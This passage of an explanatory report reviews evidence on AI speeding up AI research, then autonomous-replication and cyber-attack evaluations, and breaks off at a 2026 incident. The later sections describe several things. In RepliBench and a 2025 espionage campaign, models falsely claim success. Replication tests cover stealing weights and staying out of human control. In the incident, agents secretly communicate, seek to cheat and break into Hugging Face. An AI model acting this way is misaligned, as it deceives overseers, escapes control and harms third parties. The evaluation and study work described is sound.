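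Suppose one idea in twenty works. A team that can test only one idea has a 5% chance of success if it picks at random, or 10% if its judgement doubles that chance. A team that can test 150 ideas picked at random has a 99.95% chance of finding at least one that works, provided the ideas succeed or fail independently. Variations on one approach may all fail together, so a narrow range of ideas does most harm when the usual approach is wrong. The usual approach worked for well-studied failures such as sycophancy.

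Quick and easy testing also requires a score people can trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such score. Many of its tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Everyone might then believe an unsafe system was safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive them. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make every test slow. In such cases, someone has to choose between ideas before the results are in.

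In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make that choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt confident and clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

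Part of the gap arose because the models focused on how well each proposal answered its set question, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' agreement with the researchers on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

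The human figure of 77% applies to the clearest cases, since researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, which the schedule confirms, and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web.

More fundamentally, TASTE treats an expert's opinion of an untried idea as the right answer, and in the execution study such opinions predicted results poorly. A model with a low score therefore disagrees with experts, but it would not necessarily choose worse projects. Carrying out both proposals in some of the TASTE pairs would show whether the experts or the models had chosen better.

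## How much faster AI makes research at Anthropic

The automated researchers in those experiments worked on small models and on problems that could be scored quickly, but Anthropic also uses AI in its everyday work of building new models. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of this work, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as in earlier years. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, Fortune (2026) reported. But Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published in April, put the overall acceleration from AI at well under twofold and described the gain as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

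Both statements could be true, because coding is only part of a researcher's work, and researchers' work is only part of what makes models better. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold rise in code would speed up researchers' work overall, and how much it would speed up the improvement of models. To measure the rise, he compared the code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the average for 2021 to 2024.

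### From code to research output

Kwa uses a production function, an economist's formula for how much a given mix of inputs will yield. The most common kind is the Cobb-Douglas function. With code and all other research work as the two inputs, it is:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and the other work includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If AI multiplies the amount of code by eight and changes nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, which gives 8^0.5, or 2.83. This figure is the researcher uplift, meaning that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.83 times faster.

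The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that code can substitute for other work to a particular degree. Kwa also tries other degrees, using a more general formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Its setting, σ, is zero for perfect complements such as left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without right ones. It is one for Cobb-Douglas and higher for closer substitutes, such as butter and margarine. For each value of σ, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code.

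| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because Kwa starts from how much code people produced, not how fast they produced it. If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding once it becomes quick, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become enormously faster. They then have a lot of time left for everything else. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the same amount of code.

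These effects cancel out almost exactly when code rises eightfold. This is partly a coincidence, because they cancel most closely at a rise of e², or about 7.4 times. If code had risen 20 times, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give estimates from 3.4 to 6.0.

At σ = 0, every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, which makes that work a strict bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, researchers could only shift the half of their time spent coding to other work, which would double both that work and the code they could use. Kwa concludes that an eightfold increase in code rules out a strict bottleneck. He also doubts that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17% of their time coding. If neither is true, σ is 0.5 or higher.

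That conclusion holds only if researchers write no more code than they can use. People facing a strict bottleneck could still merge eight times as much code, but at least three quarters of it would add nothing to their research.

The choice of β matters far more than the choice of σ. The uplift is 8^(1/3), or 2, if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about β but keeps it at one half throughout. His finding that the uplift exceeds 2 holds only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time.

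Kwa converts researcher uplift into an overall pace of progress with a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt: pace = researcher uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula includes compute, or computing power, because researchers need it to run experiments. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress about 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

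Eight times as much code can therefore come with less than twice the progress. The April system card came out just after the first quarter, when the code figure was 5.8 times the old level. Applying the same steps to that figure gives an uplift of 2.4 and a pace of 1.6, which is closer to "well short" of a doubling. But Anthropic hasn't published how it reached its estimate, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

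### How much of the extra code is useful?

The calculation treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line written by hand in 2022. One reason to doubt this is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't (95% confidence interval). Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, which lowers the uplift from 2.83 to 2.1.

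Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, to 8 times the old level two quarters later. In his experience, the newer models are not much wordier than the previous ones.

Some of the extra code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. People may do such jobs more than 20 times faster with AI, but nobody would have done them by hand. If AI speeds up routine code far more than code in which mistakes are serious, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, even before correcting for wordy code.

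The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most progress. Kwa admits this is dubious, since writing code with AI can be more fun than the alternatives. Anthropic's count includes people who build products as well as researchers, so part of the increase may not be research code.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and he thinks only very large effects of this kind would bring it below two. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Moderate effects would also bring the uplift below two if they occurred together. For example, if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, then eight times as much code contains only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift is 1.6.

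Kwa also assumes that AI gives no help with work other than coding, which may make his estimates too low. If AI makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, his main estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22, and the discounted one from 1.6 to about 1.9. In Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, the median answer was that AI had raised people's output fourfold. This suggests that AI helps with more than code, although METR's earlier trial gives good reason to distrust such answers.

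### What developers felt and what METR measured

In that trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of the error to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

In a follow-up, METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, so judging the work by tests alone would have made it seem nearly done.

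Those models are now almost two years old, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that more recent models do speed developers up materially, and probably by more than the new data show. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to work without it. Many also run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer measures how much they get done. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

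Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on people to judge their own speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable work they did. The two can differ when people take on extra jobs only because AI does them quickly. Kwa writes that the self-reported uplift in METR's survey averaged a factor of around two across a wide range of engineers and researchers.

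In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, all participants used AI on the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and each participant had eight hours of their own working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

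Nobody could leave out an inconvenient task, and the result did not depend on participants' impressions. But the pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The task is also pure execution in that METR had already chosen the goal and anyone could tell whether a change had helped by timing the script.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

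All of these studies look at individual workers, but the larger question is whether the company is producing better models sooner. The most direct evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself.

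Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one.

The part of the case that METR could publish rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of them fit about equally well.

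The speed-up drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the following year look better than it was.

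In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that progress did not simply jump once when Mythos arrived and then continue at the old rate. He points out that the public models alone could fit that pattern, but it no longer fits when the unreleased internal models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase in pace, a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

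The size of this speedup is the most important number for judging what AI contributes, and outsiders have almost no way to check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

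The remaining interview evidence gives some idea of how AI helps. Brinsa recounts one researcher's example, in which staff used to leave some experiments undone because coding an idea could take up to two days. With AI, they now test far more ideas. AI helps here with execution, but it also changes which ideas get tested, because researchers no longer have to be fairly sure of an idea before trying it.

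Staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, the company could be progressing only twice as fast, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and may then show nothing useful.

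### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess, among other things, the danger from AI that automates research and development. METR had criticized the evidence in earlier reports. The February 2026 report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through such automation. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not establish it. The staff survey behind it was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

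METR also objected that the February report neglected the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. By August this was the main issue. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic was less definite, putting its central estimate just below two but calling it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa writes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

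According to Cotra, Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI's automation of research is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought it already had.

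The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without having observed a doubling. Such a declaration would be consistent with METR's estimate but wouldn't confirm it.

### What "well-specified" leaves out

METR's estimate of a doubling is limited to well-specified tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page on its long-running test of how large a task models can complete, describes such tasks as self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a computer can check. In a note on the test's limits, METR (2026) acknowledged that real work often requires knowledge of the surrounding project, has a vague goal and is messy in other ways. Developers can also train their models on anything a computer can grade, so scores on gradable tasks tend to overstate how well models do on other tasks.

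In November, METR published results from tasks that depend more on judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarised two of the tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models also did poorly on research proposals in TASTE, although both philosophy and proposals are judged against human opinion, which may be wrong. The result on evaluation designs is stronger evidence because METR's staff build evaluations for a living and would have used the designs themselves.

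High scores on the capabilities index do not guarantee good work on ordinary office tasks either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on the index. METR's assessment relies on a version of this index, so a doubling in the rate of improvement on the index may correspond to less than a doubling in the rate of improvement at research.

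Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) similarly judged that the model, one of the strongest recent ones, was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, although it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. Anthropic's own figures also suggest that people still have a large role. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

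The acceleration can still be real, because much of AI development consists of well-specified problems, such as making a training script run faster. A company can make quick progress on these with AI while its staff still choose the research direction.

### Is compute the real limit?

Kwa started with code and estimated the effect on progress. Cotra instead asks how much faster researchers must be if AI has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Models improve through both larger training runs and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only the methods sped up, progress in methods would have to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

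Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally and so squares the figure, which puts the uplift to researchers at four to nine times. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the higher pace takes more and more help. Her final guess, which she calls very uncertain, is an uplift of about ten times.

She notes that this is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support because developers badly misjudged their own speed in 2025. A figure that high is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the spring. Under his Cobb-Douglas formula, code alone could produce a tenfold uplift only if people wrote 100 times as much of it. Either AI was helping a great deal with other research work by October, or the acceleration due to AI is smaller than METR thinks, or progress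 depends less on compute than Cotra's formula assumes.

Both calculations treat compute as an important input but not a hard limit. With a Cobb-Douglas function, enough help for researchers can always make up for a shortage of compute. If labour and compute are stronger complements than that function assumes, a fixed supply of compute limits how much AI can speed up research. The table keeps Greenblatt's weights and holds compute fixed, and its last column illustrates this case with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

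| Researcher uplift | Overall pace, Cobb-Douglas | Overall pace, stronger complements |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 |

Under the last column's assumption, a company that had already doubled its pace would gain almost nothing more from faster researchers, while under the Cobb-Douglas assumption it could still gain a lot. A measured doubling is consistent with both, so we can't tell from METR's headline figure how much more the pace could increase.

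Past trends give some support to the view that compute determines the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. The arrival of reasoning models coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, attributes part of the recent pace to the growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow so quickly. However, developers had adopted reasoning models well before October 2025, so their arrival doesn't easily explain a further doubling after that date.

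The strongest evidence against compute as the present limit is METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Compute is also still growing, by Kwa's estimate about threefold a year, which would raise any ceiling of the kind in the table. The researcher who used to skip experiments blamed the days it took to implement them, not a shortage of machines, at least for experiments of that size.

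But a shortage of compute could later stop the acceleration, even if compute didn't cause it. Once AI makes experiments quick to set up, researchers may have more of them ready than their machines can run. Research judgement would then become more valuable, and models were weakest at it in METR's tests. A model that learned to choose experiments well would get more progress out of the same machines.

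Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers cannot see how much compute the company's experiments need or how long those experiments wait for it.

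## Autonomous replication and long cyber operations

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent obtains resources, copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The goal in a test of this ability needs almost no thought, whereas people still choose most of the research goals at Anthropic. The definition is also more or less the whole plan, so the open question is whether an agent can complete every step and recover when something goes wrong. These tests therefore come closer than most research tasks to measuring execution alone.

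Long cyber operations are similar, except that finding a way into a well-defended system can take some creativity. But the overall sequence of an attack is standard, and much of the work is getting from one stage to the next.

### The 2023 evaluation

These tests began with the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude model. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, let each model write out its reasoning, run commands on a computer and see the results. Three of the agents could also browse the web and delegate subtasks to new copies of themselves.

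The researchers listed four abilities an agent would need: making money, using it to get computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another. They left out stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because someone else might already have leaked or stolen them.

The agents attempted 12 tasks, all of which the researchers considered easier than real replication. One of the simplest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to retrain a language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but consistently failed to overcome obstacles.

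In one hard task, an agent had to trick a student volunteer into giving up a password. The agent took more than a hundred actions. Near the start, it mistakenly researched a different person with the same name, and it ended up stuck in a loop on a sign-up page. In another task, an agent had to make sure its own program would restart after a crash. It guessed the program's location instead of checking, then tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if the real program had been on that machine. Both agents had a reasonable plan, and a person would probably have caught either mistake with a few seconds of checking.

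Human overseers gave the agents some help. They played outsiders so that nothing reached a real victim, and they fixed faults in the tools. They also rewrote the models' refusals, which came up ten times in the password task, or in about 6% of the agent's actions. Rewriting refusals is a form of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show the ability it has. The researchers did this because they wanted to know what the agents could do, even on tasks they would refuse.

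Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and harmless, and that training had little to do with replication.

### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a much larger test called *RepliBench*. It divides replication into four areas and covers them with 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI ran it on seven leading models of the time.

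| Area | What the agent has to do | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Good at using providers' websites and handling payments, some success at persuading simulated people to give money, no success at identity checks |
| Obtaining model weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Failed against more realistic defences |
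| Copying onto computers | Install and run itself on new machines | Struggled to set up robust copies from scratch |
| Persisting | Keep its access and stay out of human control for long periods | Struggled |

The best model passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine in their hardest form. These figures use pass@10, which counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt will pass about half the time (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), so a family can count among the 15 even if the model fails most attempts.

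Pass@10, which allows ten attempts, suits steps like renting a server, where an agent that fails can try another provider. It overstates a model's ability on steps like stealing its own weights, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm and make the next one much harder.

Other features of the test made models look worse. Some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, some skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, and some stopped early despite instructions not to. Refusals are weak evidence about ability, so part of the gap may have come from poor elicitation. Some models also reported success without having done anything, which is a real weakness in an agent working alone because no one would notice.

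The institute reported in December 2025 that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% for the best models, but it still thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### What component tests can show

RepliBench tests individual steps of autonomous replication, whereas an end-to-end test would require the whole process to succeed in one run. AISI chose what to test by adapting fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that traces how a system's failure could arise from failures of its parts. AISI broke replication down into the abilities it requires, then split those further until each was small enough to test.

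If a model can't do a necessary step, it can't do the whole task. AISI makes roughly this inference, and adds that passing every component would not guarantee that a model could replicate.

If an agent can get around a step, failing that step is weaker evidence that it can't complete the whole task. An agent that can't pass an identity check has trouble opening a bank account, but it might be paid in cryptocurrency or find a person willing to open the account for it. An agent built on a model whose weights anyone can download has no need to steal them. The strength of the evidence also depends on how hard the testers tried, since a better scaffold or more training might have let the model pass.

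Passing tests of individual steps is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an agent passes each of four necessary steps 90% of the time. However the failures are related, its chance of passing all four is between 60% and 90%. The lower limit is 60% because the chance of failing at least one step is at most four times 10%, or 40%. With 20 steps at 95% each, the range is 0% to 95%, so an agent could score 95% on every task family in a test the size of RepliBench and still never complete the whole sequence.

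These limits also assume that the agent does as well in a full run as in the separate tests, which is doubtful. Testers prepare a clean starting point for each separate test, but in a full run the agent starts each step with whatever the previous steps left it, including mistakes it hasn't noticed, and has only the money it has earned. The 2023 agent that researched the wrong person might have done well on a separate test of writing the message.

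One family of RepliBench tasks comes closer to an end-to-end test. An agent has to install a working copy of itself on another machine in a network, and the copy then has to do the same. A copy with a small defect may appear to work but fail when it tries to replicate. Models struggled with this kind of task in 2025. A complete test would also require the agent to earn money from real people and avoid real attempts to shut it down. AISI lists realistic end-to-end tests as future work and describes them as a significant challenge because real systems are so complex.

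### Simulated services and identity checks

For safety, AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers wherever it could. A simulated sign-up page can include email and text-message verification, but it is unlikely to reproduce a company's fraud detection or a support worker who finds an application odd. The 2023 agents used some real websites and immediately met such obstacles. A security check deterred one agent from using a web host, and an overseer ended another agent's browsing session when the agent encountered a CAPTCHA.

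Obstacles like these stop an agent only while it lacks a particular ability. In RepliBench, no model produced a photograph and matching identity document good enough to fool a simple "Know Your Customer" check, the procedure financial companies use to verify their clients' identities. AISI expected scores to improve quickly because developers had released better image generators since the tests. Companies can also tighten their checks, so a score on a fixed simulation from 2025 is a poor guide to whether a current model could fool a real bank.

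### Time horizons

Replication tests cover one kind of project. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a more general measure of how much an agent can do, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

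METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve relating success to human time. If t is the human time and h the horizon, the curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance of success is one half at t = h, and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 40 hours and, for simplicity, a β of 1 would succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes. An agent that must keep itself running for months may need 99% reliability on steps it can't repeat.

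Retrying a step helps an agent only if it sometimes succeeds at that step. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent. No number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

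Horizons have grown faster than people close to the measurements expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March, METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. METR updated the measure in November with longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

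The trend is more reliable than any single figure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, partly because there are few long tasks with known difficulty. The January version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long people would take on the other 26.

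*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some experts can't complete.

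The same proportional increase in human time can also add more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for AI without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so the flat stretch doesn't explain their recent gains.

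A bigger doubt is whether the horizons apply outside METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal company data to calculate that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR didn't measure those horizons directly. But OpenAI also reported, according to a summary by Newsroom America, that its models do worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original ones.

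Replication falls somewhere between the two kinds of work. Success is easy to check, as in METR's tasks, because a copy either runs or doesn't. But the agent would have to work in conditions as messy as those of any office job, with some people trying to stop it. A week-long horizon on prepared tasks is good evidence that agents can now sustain long technical work, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to succeed at replicating.

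### Cyber ranges

AISI runs end-to-end tests of cyber attacks, which are easier to contain than replication. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for simulated attacks. The attack on a company network requires 32 steps, and the one on an industrial control system requires seven. The agent gets standard tools and a fixed computing budget, but no help along the way.

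AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

The same models also got further with more computing power. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added a similar amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The person running the agent needs no extra skill to do this, and to that extent money can replace expertise in a cyber operation. Money could not do so at Stepnogorsk, where the plant had funds and documents but still needed years.

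In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate would require about 96% reliability on each. But the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so agents could continue after mistakes that might have led a real security team to shut them out.

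RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* identifies the lack of active defenders as the main problem with current tests. It expects models to outgrow cyber ranges made up of passive systems soon, and recommends adding defenders who respond. Persistence is less useful against a defender, because each failed attempt gives the defender information. The RAND researchers also saw one model build on another model's earlier progress on the same system, which saved time and money. A half-repaired system may therefore be easier to attack than a test on a fresh one would suggest.

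AISI has also described a weakness in a real system, rather than one planted in a practice network. An ordinary user could have reached other users' work and data by combining five independent steps. A model found this route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but considered it unintuitive and unlikely to come up in a routine review. Devising the plan was the hard part, so the model's contribution was partly ideation. It found the idea through inexpensive, persistent searching, much as the automated researchers at Anthropic found their training methods.

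### The 2025 espionage campaign

Real attackers can do part of the work themselves and leave the rest to the agent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and built the system that ran the agents, then stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, mostly to approve moving to the next stage or to decide which data to take. Between those points, the agents carried out a long series of small technical tasks on their own, faster than any human team could have.

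Humans did a small share of the work, but that share was mainly judgement. They also checked Claude's results, because it often overstated them, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Earlier that year, RepliBench had found the same fault in models that claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't begun.

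If AI took over 80% to 90% of the time an operation used to need and did that part instantly, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at between five and ten times, or less if the agents had to wait for people. The estimated share of work doesn't measure how much of the difficulty AI handled. The group was skilled enough to build the system, so the campaign shows what AI can do for a capable team but not what it would do for a beginner. Anthropic could see only its own side of the operation, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

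### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of agents carried out a long attack with no people directing it. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were mistakenly made impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, looked for ways to cheat, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

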